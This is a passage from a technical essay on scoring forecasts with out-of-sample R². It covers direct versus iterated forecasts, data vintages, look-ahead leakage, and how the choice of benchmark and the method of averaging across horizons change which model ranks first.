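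The 35 price, wage and money series were an exception. With four lags, their direct forecasts 12 months ahead had an MSE 13 per cent lower on average, but this advantage disappeared with 12 lags. Inflation seems to depend on a long history, which a four-lag model misses. Direct estimation makes up for some of this, but adding lags works equally well.

*Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* reached a similar view from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, and direct forecasts may do better when the model gets the dynamics wrong. However, *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (Łapiński and Ziółkowski, 2025) found that combinations of direct forecasts beat combinations of iterated ones by 33 per cent on average. This does not necessarily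 contradict the 2006 results, since combining forecasts tends to reduce estimation noise, the weakness of the direct method.

Iterating a model with extra predictors requires forecasting those predictors too, so researchers sometimes forecast directly instead. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which forecasts how much prices fluctuate from day to day, iterates the models that use only past volatility. For three models with extra predictors, such as sudden price jumps, it uses direct estimation because each predictor would otherwise have needed its own forecasting model.

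Describing a benchmark as "an autoregression" is therefore incomplete, because out-of-sample R² also depends on whether the autoregression's forecasts are iterated or direct. For a series with the average 24-month ratio of direct to iterated mean squared error for 12 lags, 1.10, a model exactly as accurate as the iterated autoregression has an R² of 0 against it and 0.09 against the direct one.

### Path-average forecasts

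When the target is average growth, there is another option. The researcher makes a direct forecast for each month from t+1 to t+h and averages the h forecasts:

**path-average forecast = (forecast for t+1 + … + forecast for t+h) / h**

With least squares, averaging the forecasts for the individual horizons gives the same answer as forecasting the average directly, provided that every regression uses the same predictors and the same dates. A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of past values of the target, and the weights depend only on the predictors, so the averaging can happen before or after the weighting.

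These conditions can fail, for instance if the researcher selects lags separately for each month. At h = 1 there is nothing to average, so the two methods should always agree, and comparing them is an easy test of the code. When the macroforecast developers ran this test, the autoregression's RMSEs differed by about 1 per cent because the code for one method had selected lags on a shorter sample and used four instead of the other's one.

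With machine learning, the average of the monthly forecasts differs from the direct forecast by design. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks coefficients towards zero by an amount the researcher tunes, and the two forecasts differ if tuning gives a different amount for each month. The gap can be larger with methods that select variables, such as random forests, because they may choose different predictors for each month.

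Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared direct and path-average forecasts of ten monthly US series, at horizons from 1 to 24 months, over 1980–2017. They used five machine-learning methods and 16 sets of predictors, with an autoregression and a factor model for reference. For industrial production, employment, unemployment, income and consumption, the path-average forecasts were better at most horizons. The gain in R², measured against the target's own mean, was sometimes around 0.30. For the money stock, consumer prices and producer prices, the direct forecasts were better at 6 to 12 months.

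Their explanation is that several simple relationships are easier to learn than one complicated one. If a different 25 variables matter each month, each monthly model has to find 25 predictors, but a direct model of the 12-month average has to find 300. A direct forecast is better when the same weak signal runs through every month, because the signal may be too weak to survive shrinkage in any monthly model but strong enough to survive it in the model of the average.

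The random forests' choice of predictors fits this account. When forecasting income and employment 12 months ahead, the path-average models used different predictors for the first month than for later ones, and relied on the series' own past more than twice as much as the direct model did. For consumer prices and money, both methods relied mostly on the series' own past. After the last three recessions before 2018, the direct forecasts of employment and income stayed close to the long-run average, while the path-average forecasts caught up with the recovery sooner.

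### Why errors overlap

Researchers usually move the forecast origin forward one month at a time, whatever the horizon. With h = 12, a forecast made in January covers growth from February to the following January, and one made in February covers March to the following February. The two targets share 11 months, so an unexpected jump in oil prices in any of those months affects both forecast errors.

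When the target is growth over h months, forecasts made k months apart have targets that share h − k months. If monthly growth is unpredictable noise, the correlation between their errors is (h−k)/h. For h = 12, it is 0.92 for forecasts made one month apart, 0.50 for those made six months apart, and zero at 12 months. Even the best possible forecasts can therefore have errors that are correlated over up to h−1 periods. Errors for single-month targets can be correlated too, because in a persistent series one shock affects many later values. A poor model's errors can stay correlated for longer than h−1 periods, for example if the model underestimates inflation for years.

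Overlap between forecast periods does not change the formula for R², but it means there is less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. The 38 years from 1980 to 2017 contain 456 months but only 19 separate two-year periods, and macroforecast estimates that there are about a dozen independent outcomes at that horizon. Standard errors that ignore overlap are usually too small, so Carriero and colleagues allow for correlation over h−1 months in their tests.

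### Which version of the data is the outcome

Statistical agencies revise their first estimates, sometimes for years. Carriero and colleagues cite evidence that revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A revision of that size can change which forecast is more accurate. Suppose a model forecasts growth of 2.0 per cent and the benchmark forecasts 3.0, while the first estimate is 2.2 and the latest figure is 3.1. Against the first estimate, the model's squared error is 0.04 and the benchmark's is 0.64. Against the latest figure, they are 1.21 and 0.01.

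The version of the data, or vintage, is therefore part of the definition of the target. Policymakers and markets react to the first estimate, but it is noisy. The latest figure is usually the best measurement, but it may include changes in definitions that no forecaster could have predicted, and it changes whenever the agency revises its data. Carriero and colleagues use the figures published about six months after the target date to avoid both the noise of the first release and later revisions.

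Researchers should report which vintage they use so that others can reproduce the score. The 2021 paper did not state its vintage, so the macroforecast developers used the January 2018 vintage, the first published after the sample ended. Both end points of a growth calculation must also come from the same vintage. If an agency moves the base year of real GDP from 2012 to 2017, the difference between a level from the new vintage and one from the old includes several years of price changes.

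### How future data leak in

Most of the ways in which a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise can use information from the future are mistakes about dates.

- The researcher trains a direct model on targets that were incomplete at the origin. With h = 12, the latest complete target is the one that started 12 months before the origin. Any later training row contains outcomes that the forecaster could not have seen. Marcellino and colleagues end each training sample at the last complete target, and the volatility study does the same.
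- The forecast made in month t uses the figure for month t, although the agency publishes it in month t+1.
- The predictors come from today's revised data instead of the figures available at the origin.
- The researcher fills gaps, standardises variables or extracts factors on the whole sample before the exercise starts. The macroforecast replication fills missing values using only the data available at each origin. To save computing time, it re-estimates the method for doing so every 24 months.
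- The researcher chooses lag lengths or the amount of shrinkage after seeing the whole sample. Marcellino and colleagues chose the number of lags again at every origin.
- A model trained in advance on a large collection of series may already have seen the outcomes. Carriero and colleagues avoided this by pre-training their network only on simulated series. They then adapted it at each origin, using simulations from models that they had estimated on the vintage available at the time.

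Even their exercise uses a little hindsight, as they acknowledge. The rules for transforming each series came from a study of the full revised sample and were not all available to a forecaster in 1999, when their test begins.

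## Why R² at one horizon cannot be compared with R² at another

A model's out-of-sample R² can be higher a year ahead than a quarter ahead even if its forecasts are less accurate a year ahead. The denominator of R² is the benchmark's MSE, which also changes with the horizon. If the benchmark's MSE grows by a larger proportion than the model's between the two horizons, the model's R² rises.

### One set of forecasts, two opposite patterns

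An autoregression with one lag, or AR(1), shows the problem exactly. Write the series as its deviation from its mean:

**y(t+1) = φ·y(t) + ε(t+1)**

Here φ is a coefficient between 0 and 1, and ε is a shock that nobody can predict. Assume that the forecaster knows φ and the mean. Substituting the equation into itself until it reaches period t+h gives

**y(t+h) = φ^h·y(t) + a weighted sum of the shocks from t+1 to t+h**

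The shocks average zero, so the best forecast of y(t+h) is φ^h·y(t). The correlation between y(t) and y(t+h) is also φ^h, so replacing ρ with φ^h in the earlier benchmark formulas gives an MSE of σ²(1 − φ^(2h)) for this forecast, σ² for the mean and 2σ²(1 − φ^h) for no-change.

Dividing the first MSE by each of the other two gives the best forecast's scores:

- against the mean: **R² = φ^(2h)**
- against no-change: **R² = 1 − (1 − φ^(2h)) / (2(1 − φ^h)) = (1 − φ^h) / 2**

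The second formula simplifies because 1 − φ^(2h) equals (1 − φ^h)(1 + φ^h). The table shows the results for φ = 0.8 and σ² = 1.

| Horizon | MSE of best forecast | MSE of no-change | Best forecast's R² against the mean | Best forecast's R² against no-change | The mean's R² against no-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
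| 12 | 0.995 | 1.86 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A researcher who used the mean as the benchmark would find the model of almost no use 12 periods ahead. With the no-change benchmark, the same forecasts look best at that horizon. The no-change forecast does badly there because it carries today's deviation from the mean forward in full, when on average only 7 per cent of it will remain. Forecasting the mean every time gives an R² of 0.46 against no-change at h = 12, and the autoregression adds less than 0.01 to that.

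The value of φ affects how quickly each R² changes with the horizon, but not the direction of the change. For a very persistent monthly series with φ = 0.98, R² against the mean falls from 0.96 at one month to 0.38 at 24 months, while R² against no-change rises from 0.01 to 0.19. As the horizon lengthens, R² against the mean always approaches 0 and R² against no-change approaches 0.5.

R² against the mean is the easier of the two to read along a row, because the mean's MSE stays the same and R² falls whenever the model's MSE rises. The mean's MSE is constant only for single-period targets, because averaging over more periods smooths the target and lowers that MSE. In the AR(1) with φ = 0.8, the best forecast of the average over the next four periods has an R² of 0.45 against the mean, compared with 0.17 for the fourth period alone. For the 12-period average and the twelfth period alone, the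 figures are 0.20 and 0.005.

### Inflation forecasts scored against no-change

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, forecast US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, with just over 200 forecasts at each horizon, starting in 2007. They tested a no-change forecast, an AR(1), a Phillips curve, a linear regression on nine predictors and four machine-learning methods: a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients) and support vector regression (which ignores small errors when it fits a curve). They mainly wanted to know whether machine learning keeps its advantage when forecasters have only the data published at the time, so they ran everything on both real-time and revised data.

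The paper cites Campbell and Thompson for its out-of-sample R², but it uses the no-change forecast as the benchmark instead of their prevailing mean. The table shows the real-time scores.

| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| Phillips curve | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| Linear regression, nine predictors | −0.44 | −0.80 | −0.03 |
| Random forest | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
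| Gradient boosting | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Elastic net | −0.25 | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| Support vector regression | −0.93 | −0.21 | 0.39 |

No model beats the no-change forecast at three months, and all but one beat it at 12. On revised data, the R² of gradient boosting rises from −0.13 to 0.47 and then 0.54 as the horizon lengthens. Agyekum and Obese connect these results with earlier findings that machine learning adds most value at longer horizons. But R² also goes from negative to positive for the AR(1) and the Phillips curve, which are not machine learning models. This tends to happen with any forecast that returns towards the mean when the benchmark is a no-change forecast.

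The effect is stronger because the target is inflation over the previous 12 months, so a forecaster looking three months ahead already knows nine of the 12 monthly price changes. The no-change forecast also contains those nine months, but at 12 months ahead it contains none of the target's months. Suppose monthly inflation were pure noise around a constant mean, and a forecaster combined the known months with the mean for the unknown ones. The R² against the mean would be 0.75 at three months, 0.50 at six and 0 at 12. Against no-change it would be 0.50 at all three horizons. Whether skill appears to decline with horizon therefore depends on the benchmark, even though this forecaster cannot predict any future month's deviation from the mean.

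Agyekum and Obese do not test a mean benchmark, since none of their eight models is a constant forecast, but their published errors allow a rough comparison with one. The comparison assumes that the mean forecast's RMSE was 2 percentage points at every horizon, a round number for a period in which inflation went from below zero to almost 9 per cent.

| Horizon | RMSE of gradient boosting | Its R² against no-change | Its R² against the assumed mean | R² of no-change against the assumed mean |
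|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.87 | −0.16 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 6 months | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 12 months | 1.30 | 0.63 | 0.57 | −0.15 |

If the mean forecast's error is about the same at every horizon, gradient boosting's R² against the mean is highest at three months and lowest at 12. The assumed size of that error changes the scores but not their order. But gradient boosting's R² against the no-change forecast rises with the horizon, because the no-change forecast's RMSE grows from 0.81 points to 2.14.

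Under the same assumption, a constant forecast would have scored about 0.13 against no-change at 12 months. That is close to the AR(1)'s 0.12 and would account for most of the gain of the Phillips curve, the elastic net and the random forest. It does not account for the gain of gradient boosting, whose R² against the AR(1) is 0.57 at six months and 0.58 at 12. A constant forecast can score above 0.5 against no-change only if the series is negatively correlated with its value h periods earlier. If gradient boosting's results are sound, it captured something that the simpler models missed.

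There are two reasons for caution. Agyekum and Obese tested gradient boosting against the Phillips curve and got p-values of 0.10 at six months and 0.22 at 12, despite the large gaps in MSE. The RMSE of gradient boosting also rose by only 4 per cent between the three- and six-month horizons, while those of the other seven models rose by 27 to 78 per cent. Training on incomplete targets, the first leak in the previous section, could cause this. The paper states that no model had seen the target it was forecasting, but that would not rule out training on the targets of the few months just before it.

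Data revisions had little effect on the models that used only inflation and unemployment. The linear regression also used GDP, payrolls and a second price index, all of which statistical agencies revise heavily. Its RMSE was higher on real-time data than on revised data, and the gap grew with the horizon, from 0.07 points at three months to 0.30 at six and 0.39 at 12. With revised data, its R² at 12 months would have been 0.31 instead of −0.03.

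R² can also rise with the horizon when the benchmark is something other than a no-change forecast. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, compare a new method with a standard factor model on the FRED-MD data. Their method beats the factor model for 92 to 99 per cent of the monthly series, and the gains grow as the horizon lengthens from one month to 12. Some of that growth could come from the factor model forecasting worse than the mean at long horizons. A method that stays closer to the mean would then gain without containing more information about the distant future. Reporting the mean's score at each horizon would show how much of the gain arises this way.

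### A fixed denominator: the predictability ratio

Some economists have built measures specifically to compare horizons. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, compare a short-run forecast with a long-run forecast of the same series. For squared errors, their measure is

**P(j,k) = 1 − MSE(j periods ahead) / MSE(k periods ahead)**, where j is smaller than k

Both MSEs are for the best forecast given the available information. If the researcher fixes k, for example at 40 quarters, and varies j, every value has the same denominator, so the decline from one horizon to the next comes only from the forecasts.

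A stationary series keeps returning to a fixed mean and has a stable variance, so the best forecast far ahead is the mean. With a large k, P is therefore the same as R² against the mean, and the AR(1) example again gives 0.64, 0.17 and 0.005. Unlike R² against the mean, P also works for a series with no fixed mean. In a random walk, each period adds an independent shock to the last value, so the MSE j periods ahead is j times the one-period MSE and P(j,k) is 1 − j/k. R² against a no-change forecast would be zero at every horizon, because no-change is the best forecast of a random walk.

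For such a series, P depends heavily on the choice of k. At a one-year horizon, a quarterly random walk has a P of 0.90 if k is 40 quarters and 0.50 if k is eight. Researchers can compare P across horizons only if they use the same k.

Diebold and Kilian applied the measure to US investment data for 1947–94, with k set to 40 quarters. For total private investment, P was close to 80 per cent one quarter ahead, about 20 per cent a year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. Changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable beyond a year, while investment in structures, such as factories and offices, still had a P above 20 per cent five years ahead. The 90 per cent confidence intervals were often wide, especially for structures.

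These figures come from autoregressions fitted to the whole sample, so they estimate how predictable a series is from its own past, not how accurate forecasts were on held-out data. They also depend on how the researcher removes the trend. Diebold and Kilian used a straight-line trend for most of the investment series. In a separate exercise with data simulated from an economic model, they removed a flexible trend with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, and most series then had almost the same hump-shaped pattern of predictability. An artificial shock series had that pattern too after the same filtering, which suggests that the filter created it.

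### Where forecasts run out of content

A forecaster might simply want to know how many months ahead a forecast is still worth making. John Galbraith's *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, whose journal version appeared in 2003, defines forecast content at each horizon as the proportionate reduction in MSE relative to forecasting with the mean of the series, which is an out-of-sample R² against the mean. The content horizon is the furthest horizon at which the content is above zero.

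In the AR(1) example with known parameters, the content φ^(2h) shrinks as the horizon h grows but never reaches zero. In practice, forecasters must estimate the parameters, and the estimation noise eventually outweighs the small remaining gain. Galbraith's formula for autoregressions allows for this noise. Another option is to set a minimum level of content. With φ = 0.8, content stays above 10 per cent for five periods, above 5 per cent for six and above 2 per cent for eight.

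In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) estimated content horizons for US and Canadian series from 1969 to early 2004. They used autoregressions, factor models and combinations of the two in a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, and kept the longest horizon that any method achieved. The table gives some of their US results, with a plus sign where the content lasted to the longest horizon they tried.

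| US series | At least 10% content | At least 5% | At least 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth, quarterly | 0 quarters | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |
| Industrial production growth, monthly | 0 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Real three-month interest rate | 4 months | 28 months | 30 months |
| Inflation, over one month or 12 | 36+ months | 36+ months | 36+ months |
| Government balance as a share of GDP | 16+ quarters | 16+ quarters | 16+ quarters |

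The interest rate row shows how sensitive a horizon can be to the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 per cent lengthened the horizon from four months to 28, evidently because content stayed between those two levels for two years. The estimates for the persistent series are also imprecise, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.20 on the content at the longest horizons.

Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith, in *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, found that using more data, through factor models, made forecasts of output and investment growth more accurate at short horizons. It did not extend the longest horizon at which the forecasts were useful.

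Galbraith and Tkacz also looked at about eighty published forecasting studies. The longest horizon in the median study of US GDP was eight quarters, and one study went to 40. Galbraith and Tkacz did not regard such long horizons as an error, because people may need a figure for two years ahead whether or not anyone can improve on the mean. But at those horizons, a ranking of models by R² mainly reflects which ones stay closest to the average. Combining all horizons into one score also gives weight to R² at these horizons.

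### Testing for the furthest informative horizon

Forecast content is an estimate, so a value of 0.03 from 80 forecasts could easily be due to chance. In 2014 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, reported that two-year-ahead forecasts of major economic variables had larger errors than simply forecasting the mean, but it did not test the difference statistically. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the forecast's MSE is at least as large as the variance of the target. They test the shortest horizon first and move outwards until the test fails to reject. They take the last horizon at which it rejects as the furthest informative one.

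Breitung and Knüppel developed two kinds of test. One compares the forecast's MSE with the variance of the outcomes in the test period. The other regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the slope is positive. The two can disagree, because forecasts that are biased or too volatile may have a worse MSE than the mean and still move in the right direction. A user could benefit from such forecasts after correcting them. The first test is closer to out-of-sample R², which measures the accuracy of forecasts without correcting them. Their 2021 journal article also has tests against the recursive mean, which is another name for the prevailing mean.

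A standard test of equal accuracy works badly for finding the longest horizon at which forecasts are informative. Beyond that horizon, a good model's forecast is nearly the same as the mean, so the difference between their errors comes only from estimation noise and does not follow the usual distribution. In one simulation, the forecasts were informative only one period ahead. The standard test identified that horizon correctly in 11 to 20 per cent of trials, compared with 44 to 79 per cent for the new tests.

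Breitung and Knüppel applied their tests to the average forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics collected for the G7 countries and the euro area. The forecasts covered 1996 to early 2016 and extended up to six quarters ahead. The table gives the median, across these economies, of the furthest horizon at which the forecasts were informative.

| Variable | Test on MSE | Test on slope |
|---|---|---|
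| Real GDP growth, quarterly | 1.5 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Consumer price inflation over a year | 3 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Real consumption growth, quarterly | 0.5 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 quarters | 2 quarters |

The three-quarter horizon for inflation is less impressive than it looks because annual inflation three quarters from now includes price changes that have already happened, as does Agyekum and Obese's target. Breitung and Knüppel calculate that a forecaster with some information about the current quarter should beat the mean up to that horizon even if they cannot predict future prices. The survey's US inflation forecasts from 2016 settled at about 2.3 per cent at the longer horizons, very close to the average for the test period. Forecasters could predict the effect of large changes in Japan's value-added tax, which governments usually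 announce well in advance. When Breitung and Knüppel included those periods, Japanese inflation forecasts were informative at all six quarters.

A test may find no information in a forecast that contains some. In another simulation, the series followed an AR(1) and was predictable at every horizon tested, though only weakly at the longer ones. Both tests most often put the furthest informative horizon at one period, and they identified the correct horizon in 1 to 3 per cent of trials. The results also apply only to the forecasts tested, and a better method could produce informative forecasts further ahead.

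The studies agree closely on output growth, where forecasts beat the mean for a quarter or two. They seem to contradict each other on inflation, where forecasts beat the mean for at least 36 months in Galbraith and Tkacz's results but for three quarters in Breitung and Knüppel's. Much of the difference probably comes from the denominator of R². Galbraith and Tkacz's data include the high inflation of the 1970s and the low inflation of the 1990s, and they warn that a shift in the mean can exaggerate content horizons.

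Suppose that inflation averages 6 per cent in one half of a sample and 2 per cent in the other, with a variance of 1 around each average. The variance around the overall mean of 4 per cent is 5. A forecaster who knows only the average of the current half has an MSE of 1 and an R² of 0.80 against the overall mean, at every horizon that does not cross the break. US inflation had no such shift between 1996 and 2016, and the mean was much harder to beat.

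## What the score rewards, and how averaging can change the winner

Out-of-sample R² favours forecasts of the mean outcome because it is based on squared error. This holds when the score comes from one long sample, but it can fail when researchers average R² values from short samples. Averaging across horizons can also rank the less accurate of two models first.

### Means and medians

Suppose a forecaster believes that unemployment a year from now will be 4 per cent with probability 0.8 or, if there is a recession, 6 per cent with probability 0.2. The mean of this distribution is 4.4 per cent and the median is 4. For a forecast x of an outcome Y with mean μ,

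**expected squared error = variance of Y + (x − μ)²**

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so expected squared error is lowest at x = μ. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median. Raising x slightly increases the error for every outcome below x and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above, and these effects balance when half the probability lies on each side.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
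|---|---|---|
| Mean, 4.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Median, 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With the mean as its benchmark, the median forecast has an R² of −0.25, although both forecasts come from the same beliefs.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a way of scoring forecasts consistent for the mean if forecasting the mean always gives the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. In one of his simulations, a "statistician" who knows how a volatile asset behaves forecasts its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician's MSE was 5.07 and the pessimist's was 7.61, which gives the statistician an R² of 0.33 with the pessimist as benchmark. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Forecasting the median with the statistician's knowledge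 gave a mean absolute error of 0.86.

R² is therefore the wrong measure for median forecasts, and many survey figures are medians. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that surveys ask people to predict an outcome without specifying whether to give a mean, a median or something else. The organisers then often publish the median answer. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, uses the median from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. A median across people is not the median of any one person's distribution, but it can lose the same information. If eight of ten respondents forecast 4 per cent unemployment and two forecast 6, the median is 4 and the average is 4.4.

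A model's positive R² against a survey median may therefore partly reflect this mismatch. The mismatch raises the survey's expected squared error by the squared gap between the median and the mean, which is zero when the distribution is symmetric. The gap is probably small for next quarter's inflation and larger for unemployment, which rises quickly in recessions and falls slowly afterwards. Scoring the same forecasts on absolute error as well is an easy check. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a specific feature of the distribution.

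### Why short samples change the best forecast

R² divides the model's squared error by the benchmark's. If both were expected values, the denominator would be a constant and the mean would still be the best forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) makes this point for skill scores in general. But researchers have only samples, in which the denominator depends on the same outcomes as the numerator.

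For example, a sample might have one outcome, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and a benchmark forecast of 0. The outcome's mean is then 2.

| Forecast | R² if the outcome is 1 | R² if the outcome is 3 | Expected R² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.64 |

The forecast of 1.2 has the higher expected R² even though its expected squared error is also higher. The benchmark's squared error is 1 when the outcome is 1 and 9 when it is 3, so a miss of a given size lowers R² by nine times as much when the outcome is 1. The forecaster can therefore raise expected R² by shifting the forecast towards the outcome where the benchmark's error is smaller.

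With a single outcome Y, a forecast x and a benchmark of zero, 1 − R² is the squared percentage error, (x − Y)²/Y². Gneiting gives the best forecast for this score as E[1/Y]/E[1/Y²], which in this example is (2/3)/(5/9) = 1.2.

Meteorologists had found the same problem in forecasts of probabilities. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are built from a proper score. They add that Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting under one common skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

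The example above behaves the same way. Suppose the outcomes are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the forecaster must give the same forecast for all of them. The forecast with the highest expected R² is 1.20 for a sample of one outcome, 1.41 for two, 1.70 for four, 1.91 for ten and about 1.99 for 80. As the sample grows, the benchmark's MSE settles near its expected value of 5, so it acts like a constant. In a very long sample, the forecast of 2 has an R² of 0.80 and the forecast of 1.2 has 0.67.

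Averaging R² over many short samples does not have this effect, because each R² has its own erratic denominator. Averaging over 1,000 samples of one outcome each would give about 0.80 for the forecast of 1.2 and 0.44 for the forecast of 2. More samples would only make the wrong ranking more certain. The same can happen, less severely, when a study calculates R² for each year or country and averages the results. The problem can also arise at long horizons, because 38 years of data contain only 19 separate two-year periods.

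Short samples also bias R² downwards. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good forecasters whose errors are independent and normally distributed. With N forecasts, the expected R² of either one against the other is

**1 − N/(N − 2)**

The bias is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.03 for 80. Whichever forecaster is the benchmark, the other looks worse, and averaging a hundred samples of ten forecasts still gives about −0.25. The bias is probably smaller for real models, because a model and its benchmark miss the same surprises, so their errors are correlated. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which is unbiased but depends on the variable's units.

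Hawinkel and colleagues found a similar bias in simulations of cross-validation, in which researchers hold out each part of the data in turn. They used datasets of 20 to 100 observations, usually split into ten parts. Adding up the squared errors from all the parts before dividing gave an unbiased R². When they instead calculated R² for each part with that part's own variance as the denominator and averaged the results, the average was far too low in small datasets and still somewhat low with 100 observations.

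Researchers can avoid most of these problems by adding up errors over time before dividing. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, do this for the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. For each industry, they divide the model's total squared error over 1990–2016 by the total for a forecast of zero, and subtract the ratio from one. They then average the 17 scores to get an R² of 0.049. This average gives every industry the same weight, however volatile its returns.

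### One pair of models, two winners

In this invented example, two models forecast the same variable one month and 12 months ahead.

| | Benchmark's MSE | Model A's MSE | Model B's MSE | Model A's R² | Model B's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two R² | | | | **0.11** | 0.10 |
| Pooled R² | 11 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 0.04 | **0.10** |

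The pooled R² is 1 minus the model's total MSE divided by the benchmark's total MSE. Model A wins on average R² and Model B wins on pooled R². The two methods differ only in their weights, because pooled R² is also an average of the two cells' scores:

**pooled R² = (1/11) × R² at 1 month + (10/11) × R² at 12 months**

Each cell's weight is its share of the benchmark's total MSE. Model A wins whenever the one-month horizon has more than 4/9 of the weight, so the ranking depends on how much the reader cares about each horizon.

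The choice of benchmark can also change which model has the higher average score, although it cannot change which model wins within a cell. Suppose the researcher chose a weaker benchmark, with an MSE of 1.5 at one month. Model A's scores would be 0.47 and 0.02, an average of 0.24, and Model B's would be 0.40 and 0.10, an average of 0.25. Model B now wins, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

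The choice of benchmark does not affect the ranking by pooled R², because both models have the same denominator, but the researcher's definition of the target does. Switching from average monthly growth to cumulative growth multiplies every 12-month MSE by 144 and leaves every cell's R² unchanged. The one-month horizon would then have almost no weight in the pooled score.

The real-time inflation forecasts of Agyekum and Obese, from the previous section, show how much a model's ranking can depend on the averaging method. The table combines their rounded scores at three, six and 12 months in four ways. The geometric column is 1 minus the geometric mean of the three MSE ratios (the cube root of their product).

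| Model | Average R² | Median R² | Geometric | Pooled R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Random forest | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Phillips curve | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| AR(1) | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Support vector regression | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

Gradient boosting ranks first on all four measures. Support vector regression ranks last on the first three and ties with the random forest for second on the fourth. The Phillips curve and the AR(1) do worse than the no-change benchmark on average R² but better on pooled R², because the 12-month horizon, where the no-change forecast was weakest, has 66 per cent of the weight in the pooled score.

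### Which average suits which reader

Pooling makes sense for someone who uses forecasts of a single variable and for whom a two-point error is equally harmful at every horizon. A central bank that plans policy around the path of inflation might be in this position. Pooling does not work across variables with different units.

Averaging R² with equal weights suits a researcher who wants to know how much a method typically improves on a benchmark across many series. However, R² cannot exceed 1 but has no lower bound, so one very negative value can cancel several good ones. This can happen even when the model's errors are tiny in absolute terms, if the benchmark is very accurate.

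Goulet Coulombe averages the percentage reduction in error over all targets and horizons with equal weights, and divides by the standard deviation of those reductions. A model with steady gains therefore ranks above one with the same average but more variable gains. In the invented example, Model A reduces MSE by 20 and 2 per cent, with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 12.7, so its ratio is 0.86. Model B reduces MSE by 10 per cent in both cells, so its standard deviation is zero and its ratio is infinite. With only a few cells, this ratio can be extreme by chance.

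The median R² measures how a model does in a typical cell, and a single cell with a faulty benchmark barely affects it. But it ignores the size of the failures. A model with scores of 0.10, 0.10 and −5 has the same median as one with 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, so the median is a poor guide for anyone who has to use the forecasts in every cell.

Readers who do not want the choice of benchmark to affect the ranking can use the geometric mean of MSE ratios. It equals the geometric mean of the model's MSEs divided by that of the benchmark's, so changing the benchmark rescales every model's result by the same factor. It also treats gains and losses symmetrically. If a model halves the benchmark's MSE in one cell and doubles it in another, the geometric mean is exactly 1, but the average R² is −0.25.

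A geometric mean of error ratios can make a model look much better than its total error does. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict the course of AI training runs, gives an example with two runs. The forecast's absolute error was 0.05 in one run and 0.30 in the other, and the benchmark's was 0.20 in both. The ratios are 0.25 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is 0.61, for a skill score of 0.39. Summing the errors first gives a ratio of 0.875 and a score of only 0.125. A ratio close to zero in one cell pulls the geometric mean down sharply, and a perfect forecast in one cell would make it zero regardless of the errors in the others.

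The same study found that four error measures ranked the methods in much the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.82 in every cell. But the top three methods were the same under all four measures in only three of the ten cells. The choice of measure matters most for comparisons that use only the top of the table, such as counting each model's wins, a common alternative to averaging.

### Averaging over the features of models

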